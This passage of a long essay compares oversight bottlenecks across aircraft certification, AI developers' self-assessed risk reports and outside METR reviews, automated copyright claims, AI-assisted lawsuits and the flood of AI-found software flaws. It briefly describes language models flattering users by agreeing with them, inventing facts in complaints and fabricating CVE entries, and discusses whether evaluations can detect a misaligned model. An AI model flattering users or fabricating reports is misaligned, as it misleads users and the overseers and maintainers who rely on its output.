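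A month before that report, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. Nobody died. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design: Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that were meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA had taken over the inspection of every new MAX from Boeing in 2019, but its final checks did not reveal that bolts were missing behind a wall. Government inspectors who look only at the finished product can miss a fault as easily as company inspectors can.

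The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit in stages to 47. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency certified finished aircraft in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA returned the job to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency explained that its inspectors and Boeing's had been making similar findings. This shows that they were about equally strict, but not that either would find a hidden fault. The FAA also said its inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, which would be more useful than certifying finished aircraft if they do it.

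These powers apply to individual aircraft as they leave the factory. Boeing never lost its authority to approve parts of new designs, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025.

### AI developers assess themselves

AI developers have more freedom than Boeing. They assess the dangers of their own models under policies they wrote themselves, and no American regulator has to approve a model before they release it.

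Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed of these assessments. It covers risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a safety filter for chemical and biological dangers.

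Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve.

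METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's assessment of whether AI could dangerously speed up research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic's evidence, mainly a survey of 16 of its own staff, did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low in July but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

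These reviews were limited by the information Anthropic provided. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's written report, much as FAA engineers depended on Boeing's documents. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. In October 2026 it let six METR employees work in its offices with its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). This is an improvement because they can look for problems that nobody at the company thought to report.

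In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. This addresses financial conflicts but not friendships or access. METR has been willing to disagree in public, which Boeing's designees were not free to do. But METR can't stop a model's release the way the FAA can ground an aircraft.

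| | Boeing 737 MAX | AI developers' self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow step | FAA engineers understanding a changed design | Outside experts examining the developer's evidence |
| Growth of the load | No single measure; delegated tasks rose from 28 of 87 to 79 of 91 in three years | Length of task AI can do doubles about every 3.6 months |
| Time to a remedy | About 9 years, from the inspector general's warning in 2011 to the 2020 law | None yet with legal force over releases |
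| Cost | 346 lives before the remedy; more FAA work and slower approvals after it | Developers reveal secrets; the public sees redacted findings |

### Licensed verifiers

Some states want private organisations to do more of this checking. In September 2026 California created a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state is due to certify verifiers by 2028. Illinois already requires audits of AI developers, though the Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that there is not yet a profession to carry them out.

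Supporters of private verification hope that competing firms could hire experts and update their tests faster than a government agency. The state would license the verifiers and check their work, so it would need fewer specialists of its own. The FAA expected a similar benefit from delegating work to units inside manufacturers, but private verifiers would at least not be employees of the company they assess.

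The main objection is that a developer who can choose its verifier will choose a lenient one. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, provide good evidence for this. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

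A state could assign and pay AI verifiers in the same way, but checking their work would be harder than measuring a chimney's smoke a second time, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. Audits also need good records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticises the proposed federal FRONTIER Act for not making developers record decisions as they make them. Without such records, a verifier who arrives after a model's release could miss a late change, as FAA engineers missed the one to MCAS.

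Independent checking is also expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), a METR investigation into a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. A central fund could remove this dependence on developers' money if every developer had to contribute, but it would not solve the shortage of people. Random assignment works only if there are several competent verifiers to choose from, and many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

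## Copyright notices and AI-written lawsuits: what happens when complaining becomes cheap

Courts, ombudsmen and complaints departments have to deal with anyone who writes to them, whereas the people who check aircraft and AI models deal with a few large developers. Many people with a grievance used to give up before writing, because a good complaint meant spending hours on it or paying a lawyer. Software made complaining easier for large copyright owners in the 2000s, and since 2022 chatbots have made it easier for almost everyone.

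### Cost as a filter

In the simplest economic model, a person complains if

chance of winning, as the person sees it × value of winning > cost of complaining

Suppose a dispute is worth $5,000. If a complaint costs $500 in time and advice, it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10%. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $50, that threshold falls to 1%. A chatbot can also make the chance look better than it is, because language models tend to agree with their users.

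The difficulty of complaining used to keep out many weak complaints, but it was a poor filter, because who got through depended on education, free time and money at least as much as on the strength of the case. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) notes that some governments knowingly leave forms and procedures difficult to limit demand. Small changes in difficulty can have large effects. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by a third.

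### Removing copies without a judge

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 lets copyright owners get material taken off a website without going to court:

1. The owner sends the website's host a notice identifying the work and the copy. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the copy is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that he or she is acting for the owner.
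2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the person who uploaded it. In return, the owner cannot claim damages from the host, provided that the host also has a policy of banning repeat offenders.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice, which declares under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepts that the owner may sue in a federal court.
4. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued by then.

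The host therefore makes the first decision, and it has good reason to side with the copyright owner, because it could owe damages if it wrongly keeps a video up and usually loses nothing if it wrongly removes one.

This procedure suited people who wrote notices one at a time. Owners then hired firms whose software finds copies and sends notices in bulk. About fifteen years ago, Google received 250,000 takedown notices in a year, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. In 2025, owners asked Google to remove over five billion web addresses from its search engine, or nearly 10,000 a minute. One notice can list many addresses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the load has very roughly doubled every year.

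Google removed 54% of the reported web addresses from its search results. Another 35% were not in its index, so it blocked them in advance, and 8% were repeats. Google refused to act on about 3%. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent more than 60% of the requests.

In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked the quality of automated notices. They compared a random sample of about 1,800 requests with the material each one targeted. The sample came from 108 million requests in a public archive, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine over six months in 2013. In 4.2% of requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the work the owner had named. Nearly 30% of requests raised some question about their validity. For example, some did not properly identify the work, and others targeted what might have been fair use, such as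 a quotation in a review.

The 4.2% is the firmer measure of error, because a doubtful request can still be justified. At 2025 volumes, that rate would mean about 200 million mistaken requests a year. The actual rate may be lower, because Link-Busters mostly targets sites that exist to share pirated books, and TorrentFreak considers it accurate.

### YouTube's automatic claims

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over copyright infringement, and YouTube launched an automatic system called Content ID the same year. A copyright owner supplies a recording and chooses whether to block videos that copy it, track their audience or collect their advertising revenue. Software reduces the recording to a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with it. When it finds a match, it makes a claim that carries out the owner's choice. Owners choose the revenue more than 90% of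 the time. As a result, many videos stay online that a DMCA notice would have removed.

Content ID made 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. If the second half was similar, the yearly number had risen by about 70% by 2025. The 2025 figures come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*:

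| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2.5 billion |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12.8 million (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | About 8.7 million (67%) |
| Claims that the owner could pursue only by suing | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | Fewer than 107 |

YouTube would have needed about 25,000 full-time staff to spend one minute on each claim. No court system could have heard that many cases, so the claims could be handled only because Congress and YouTube together moved nearly all of these decisions out of the courts.

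The system is harder on uploaders. A dispute goes first to the company that made the claim, which has 30 days to answer. If the company upholds its claim, the uploader can appeal, and the company then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal DMCA request. That request can lead to a "copyright strike", and an uploader with three strikes can lose the whole channel. Someone who earns a few dollars from a video has little reason to take that risk.

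The low dispute rate is therefore little evidence of accuracy, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out about YouTube's first figures. EFF added that unhappy uploaders have nowhere else to go. The 67% success rate is also hard to interpret, because uploaders win automatically if the owner doesn't reply. In one small study of 29 disputes, owners released eight claims and let the other 21 expire.

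*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, gives better evidence because it reports a direct test of YouTube's Content ID software. The researchers uploaded music whose copyright status they knew and recorded how the software responded. It usually recognised the music correctly, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because owners had supplied incomplete or unverified information about their rights. YouTube does not ask when a copyright expires, so an owner can go on claiming a work that anyone may use. The researchers chose the test music, so their error rate does not apply to YouTube's claims as a whole.

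Content ID also protected the largest companies best. It flagged about 90% of works from major record labels and about 50% of works from others. YouTube limits access to owners with large catalogues, and only 4,454 of them used the system in 2025. Smaller artists usually have to pay an intermediary. YouTube has a reason to be strict. Anyone can use its ordinary removal form, and its reviewers judged that over 6% of requests made through it probably came from people who did not own the work. In its other tools, the rate was less than a tenth of that. So YouTube still filters complaints, but now by who is complaining instead of how much work the complaint takes.

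### More people sue without a lawyer

US federal courts have to accept a lawsuit from anyone who pays the $405 fee or qualifies for a waiver. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in these courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 11.33% of plaintiffs had no lawyer. Afterwards the share averaged 16.94%, and it reached 22.30% in the last quarter studied.

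The average number of cases per quarter rose by 2.9%, from 36,697 to 37,765. Cases from plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while those from plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. The increase was largest in civil rights cases and in a broad category of claims under other federal statutes. Patent and copyright cases hardly changed.

Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints of these two growing types. The test combined three features common in AI-written text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the share that scored highly on this test rose by about 14 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The table compares these high-scoring complaints with others from the same period.

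| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court entered a judgment for either side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner. The dismissal figures cover only finished cases, and weak cases tend to finish first. But the pattern makes sense, because a federal judge mainly asks whether the facts in a complaint add up to a plausible claim, and a chatbot can supply legal citations more easily than facts about the plaintiff's life. People with weaker cases may also be filing now because it takes less work. Even if the success rate stays the same, more filings will mean more plaintiffs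 win.

### Is AI the cause?

Cohen-Sasson's design cannot show whether AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time. Shah and Levy (2026) face the same problem in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They found that cases in which at least one side had no lawyer averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. They also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

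Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt was rising, and people in financial trouble can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the Trump administration also cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. The response adds that AI detectors are unreliable and that nobody had benchmarked this one on legal writing.

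The debt explanation does not fit the data well. People who fall behind on debts mostly get sued, so rising debt should have produced more defendants without lawyers. Shah and Levy found that cases where only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell, while cases where only the plaintiff lacked one nearly doubled. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with waived fees fell. Reduced enforcement could explain part of the large jump in 2025, but not the growth in the two years before. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so it rarely flags human legal writing as AI. AI is probably a large part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large.

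### Have the courts kept up?

So far, federal courts have absorbed the extra cases. Shah and Levy found that courts finished about the same share of cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. But each case involves more work. By mid-2025, the average self-represented case produced 23.3 filings, orders and other entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before. Because the number of cases also grew, the total number of entries per court rose 158%.

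Federal courts cannot easily add judges to handle the extra cases, because only Congress can create judgeships. To handle the 2025 load of self-represented cases in the same total time as the earlier average load, they would have to spend 44% less time on each one. The steady completion rate is only mildly reassuring, because delays tend to appear suddenly.

Georgetown Law objects to calling these plaintiffs a burden, since many had no other way to be heard. It points out that, in Shah and Levy's own figures, self-represented people now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often. That is a fair objection to blaming them, but the extra reading still takes time and delays other people's cases, including those of other plaintiffs without lawyers.

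### Longer letters in Britain

British public bodies complain as much about the length of the messages they receive as about the number. In BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, local government lawyers say that complaints that used to be two pages are now often ten times as long, and that some have reached 200 pages. One MP's caseworker estimated that AI wrote about half of the emails her office received. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak.

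A long letter can also make it hard to tell what the writer wants. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees information requests, says AI-written requests are often repetitive and may contain invented facts, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* report. Some letters rely on foreign court cases that have no force in Britain. Staff still have to read them, because a badly argued letter about an elderly person's care may describe a real emergency. The council in Newport, Wales, expects the trend to continue, according to Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (2026).

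More surprisingly, the increase has reached judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. People in England and Wales applied for 2,630 judicial reviews in the first half of 2026, according to *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026). At that rate the year's total would be 5,260, which is 44% more than the 3,647 in 2025, though the paper gives the increase as 36%. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI. Guy and Tomlinson are more cautious, since these caseloads have always risen and fallen for many reasons.

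Elsewhere, causes other than AI are easier to see. Complaints to the Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, but the law on renting had also changed (Loc, 2026, *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*). Schmitz and colleagues found 84 surges in 11 countries that officials or other credible sources attribute to AI. They started with 2,288 services and kept only those with such a source, so their list shows that the problem is widespread but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

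### Fees, word limits and court rules

Charging a fee is a quick way for an institution to deter weak complaints again, and Australia's government has considered this for information requests. But when Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 in 2013 for taking an employer to an employment tribunal, partly to discourage weak claims, they kept out strong claims too. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017.

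Refunding the fee to winners would be fairer. A £500 claim with a £50 deposit, refunded if the claimant wins, is worth filing if the chance of winning is above about 9%. A flat £50 fee raises that threshold only to 10%, but it also costs every winner £50. Some people cannot afford a £50 deposit, though, and it does little to deter someone who believes, from a chatbot's answer, that they will win easily.

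Some British bodies have set word limits or require people to use a template. Word limits save reading time without shutting out poorer people, and a chatbot can easily shorten a letter to fit. But word limits don't reduce the number of letters. Limiting how many each person can send requires a reliable way to check identity, which Schmitz and colleagues recommend for the most exposed services.

American federal courts already have a general rule against careless filings. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, must first make reasonable inquiries into the facts and the law, and a judge can fine those who don't. The rule covers invented citations, but someone at the court has to look up each citation to find the false ones.

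Courts have been slow to adopt new rules. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert witnesses, but this would not reduce the number of lawsuits. By November 2026 the judiciary's work on AI rules had stalled over the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI, and officials were close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some federal judges want courts to change how they manage cases instead of restricting people without lawyers.

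| | Copyright notices | AI-assisted lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Slow step | A judge deciding whether a copy was lawful | Judges and clerks reading each filing |
| Growth of the load | Requests to Google's search engine very roughly doubled every year for fifteen years | Self-represented federal cases rose by 52% from 2023 to 2025 |
| Time to a remedy | About 2 years, from YouTube's launch in 2005 to Content ID | None yet |
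| Cost | Wrong claims that uploaders must contest; weaker protection for small artists | More work per case so far; fees would shut out some strong claims |

### Could judges work faster?

Online systems already settle some disputes quickly. In the 2010s eBay said it handled about 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, 90% of them without staff. China's three Internet courts, where human judges hear shopping, copyright and other cases online, took an average of 38 days per case in 2019, which the country's highest court said was about half the usual time. These disputes are simpler than most, though, and much of the evidence is already digital.

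Other courts use AI to help judges with repetitive cases. When thousands of German car owners sued over diesel emissions, an appeal court in Stuttgart used a program called OLGA to sort the appeals and find the facts on which they differed. IBM, which built OLGA, says it cut the time per case by more than half. The vendor's own estimate is weak evidence, but the approach is sensible where lawyers file nearly identical claims. It would help less with a civil rights complaint based on one person's experience.

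In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes privately, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction cases that need no witnesses. The software summarises each side's argument, prompts both sides to confirm the summary, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews and signs it. Both sides have to agree to use the service, which removes one of the main objections to an AI judge. But defendants who would rather wait can refuse, so the service can't relieve the court of their cases.

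### Does a judgment need a human author?

People who think human judges should keep deciding cases usually begin with accountability. A judge signs the decision, another court can question the reasoning, and the legislature can remove a corrupt judge. The reasons an AI model writes may not be what produced its answer. Losing parties also accept a decision more readily if they feel that someone listened to them. If all courts used one model, they would also share its mistakes.

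The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2019 that people should judge an AI's legal decisions, not how it thinks. If experts who compare opinions without knowing who wrote them find the AI's at least as persuasive, he sees no good reason to insist on a human judge. Human judges can also reach a result first and find reasons afterwards, and a plaintiff who waits three years for a hearing before one may not feel heard either.

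An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran shows why better tests alone will not settle the argument. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on American federal judges. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favoured. The judges responded to sympathy and largely ignored precedent, while the model did the opposite. Whether the model did better depends on whether one wants judges to apply the law consistently or to notice when it is too harsh.

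For a dispute over a few hundred dollars, I think a quick AI decision is better than a year's wait, as long as the loser can ask a human to review it. For a prison sentence or the custody of a child, a person should decide from the start. But a right to human review would bring back the original problem, because AI can write appeals as easily as complaints. Content ID works partly because uploaders dispute only one claim in 200. If their software disputed one in 20, copyright owners would have to answer about 125 million disputes a year instead of 13 million.

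## Software flaws: cataloguing and fixing them when AI finds them

Software maintainers, like courts, have to deal with whatever strangers send them. Overlooking a real security flaw can leave millions of computers open to attack, so a maintainer's mistake can do far more damage than a court wrongly dismissing one plaintiff's claim. AI has made these flaws much easier to find and report, but people still check and fix most of them.

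### From report to repair

Most researchers who find a flaw follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately, keep quiet while the maintainers write a fix, and publish the details once users can install it. Many researchers limit this period of silence, called an embargo, often to 90 days, so that maintainers can't postpone the fix forever.

| Step | Who does it | How long it takes |
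|---|---|---|
| Report | A researcher | Minutes with AI, once the researcher has found something |
| Confirmation | Maintainers, who try to reproduce the problem | Hours for one report; weeks if there is a queue |
| Catalogue number | The maintainers' own organisation, or another authorised one | From no wait to several weeks |
| Analysis of severity | Mainly the US National Vulnerability Database | Days or weeks until early 2024; now often never |
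| Fix | Maintainers | Days to months |
| Installation | Whoever runs the computer | Minutes if automatic; otherwise weeks or months |

Installing the fix is often the longest step. Verizon reported in its 2024 annual study of security breaches that, after a fix came out, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws in their systems that attackers were known to be using. Mass attacks on such flaws typically began within five days.

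Each catalogued flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so everyone can refer to it by the same name. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds a severity score out of 10, a list of affected products and links to fixes, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*. A company with thousands of programs uses this information to decide what to repair first.

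### Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, started the CVE list of software flaws in 1999 and at first assigned most of the numbers that identify them. By early 2016 researchers were complaining that they waited months for a number or never got one. MITRE responded by authorising many more organisations to number flaws in their own products. About two dozen could do so in 2016, and more than 450 by 2025.

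| Year | New CVE entries (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 6,400 |
| 2017 | 14,600 |
| 2020 | 18,300 |
| 2021 | 20,200 |
| 2022 | 25,100 |
| 2023 | 29,000 |
| 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 48,200 |

The count of catalogued flaws more than doubled in one year after more organisations became able to assign identifying numbers. Some of the later growth also reflects easier numbering rather than worse software or better AI. For instance, the maintainers of Linux gained the right to assign numbers in February 2024 and now assign thousands a year.

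A software project that numbers its own security flaws doesn't have to wait for someone else to do it. The group behind PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, has numbered its own since 2019. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) contrasts this with projects that get their numbers from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. GitHub's queue has grown so long that some reviews take weeks.

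The weakness of this system is that a CVE number doesn't prove that a flaw exists. In August 2026 the security company JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVE entries from one source described flaws that AI had invented. The fake entries still reached the NVD, and one had the maximum severity score of 10 (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*).

The list also still depended on one contract. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government funding would run out the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. Some members of the programme's board announced a foundation that could take it over, and the European Union opened its own database in May. Hundreds of organisations could have kept finding and numbering flaws, but without a shared registry they might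 have given different flaws the same number or numbered the same flaw twice.

### One team analysed them

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, and a single team there analysed every new entry. In February 2024 the team almost stopped analysing them. NIST blamed the growth in software and a change in support from other agencies. By that September, more than 18,000 new entries had not been analysed.

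NIST brought in a contractor and analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But about 48,000 arrived, so the backlog grew by roughly 6,000. NIST received almost a third more entries in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If that increase continued all year and NIST worked no faster, the backlog would grow by another 22,000.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST attributed the trouble to a 263% increase in submissions between 2020 and 2025. The published counts suggest that the 2025 total was 263% *of* the 2020 total, an increase of 163%. Even at that lower rate, submissions were doubling about every three and a half years. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, admitted at a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's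 *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

That month NIST stopped trying to analyse everything. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in other critical software. SecurityWeek describes the other changes:

- NIST moved the unanalysed entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".
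- If the organisation that numbered a flaw has already given it a severity score, NIST no longer adds its own.
- NIST does not look again at an entry that someone has edited unless the edit makes a real difference to its analysis.

This was a break, because the team had a backlog it couldn't clear and gave up part of its job. NIST said the cuts to CVE analysis would stabilise the programme while it develops automated systems (CSO Online, *NIST cuts down CVE analysis amid vulnerability overload*, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026), and it took comments until 13 October. In response, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

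Scoring is therefore moving to the organisations that assign the numbers. They know their own software, which NIST's analysts often did not. In 2023 the NVD gave an old bug in curl, a free program that transfers data over the Internet, a score of 9.8. Curl's maintainers said it wasn't a security flaw, and the NVD cut the score to 3.3. But a company that scores its own flaws has a reason to play them down, and customers who can't judge the code themselves most need an independent opinion.

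### Worthless reports, then good ones

In April 2019 the curl project began paying people who reported real security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments on 31 January 2026, calling the move "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, so maintainers had to read more than twenty reports for each real flaw.

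Stenberg had tried gentler measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The reward made the problem worse, because with AI even a tiny chance of payment was worth a try.

He did not object to AI as such. By then he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. By April 2026 he said he was still getting many reports, but fewer were worthless and many were very good, and they took him hours a day. Good reports are harder to cope with in one respect, because each one needs a fix.

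Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced or weren't vulnerabilities. Daubois says a false report takes as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. If so, the team spent about seven hours on closed reports for every hour it spent confirming real flaws, though some of the closed reports led to useful improvements.

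### What the AI developers found

The developers' own figures are much larger. Mozilla said in April 2026 that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found. In May, Anthropic published results from using the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
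| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. People had checked little more than a quarter of what the model found, and maintainers had fixed one in seven of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were recent, so the share fixed was bound to rise, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

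About 91% of the flaws people checked were real. But when the same model scanned curl, it claimed five flaws and the maintainers confirmed one, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Five is a small sample, and people had already searched curl's code thoroughly, with and without AI. A model is likely to do better on code that nobody has examined closely.

Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws at once because it employs engineers, and Firefox updates itself on most users' computers. Most open-source projects have neither paid engineers nor automatic updates.

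### PHP's emergency fixes

PHP's maintainers found the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024, while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. They suspected that attackers could exploit the flaw but knew of no way to do it. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The security team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of the developers, calls the delay a "structural failure" of both the decision process and resources.

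AI then made the danger obvious. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used an OpenAI model to identify a critical flaw and reported it 12 days later, on 11 August. The flaw had the same cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, as did the security company Wiz on 24 August.

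The repair became the foundation's top security priority, and staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. They also quietly prepared large web hosts and security companies so protection would be ready when the news came out. They planned to publish fixes for two related flaws on 22 October.

Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, describes how the secret leaked on 20 October, two days before the release. At about 15:00 UTC the two CVE numbers began circulating online, with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. It couldn't publish at once because distributors were still preparing the packages that most people install. Five hours later Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies had spread.

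One supplier, Chainguard, sent the fixes to its customers before the embargo ended. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision. An early fix protects one supplier's customers but can also show attackers where to find the flaw on everyone else's servers.

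PHP published the fixes at 13:40 UTC on 21 October. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that a developer had submitted the code at 6:30 that morning, his local time, after four hours' sleep. A volunteer prepared some of the installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

Many site operators took their sites down rather than risk staying online unprotected. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline (Krebs, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took some supporting services down until it could update them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026), and Japanese banks went offline too. Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where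 to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

### Why no wave of attacks followed

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, dozens of experts said the same in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). One security company had announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim. Late in the month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the first confirmed cases, but still no mass exploitation.

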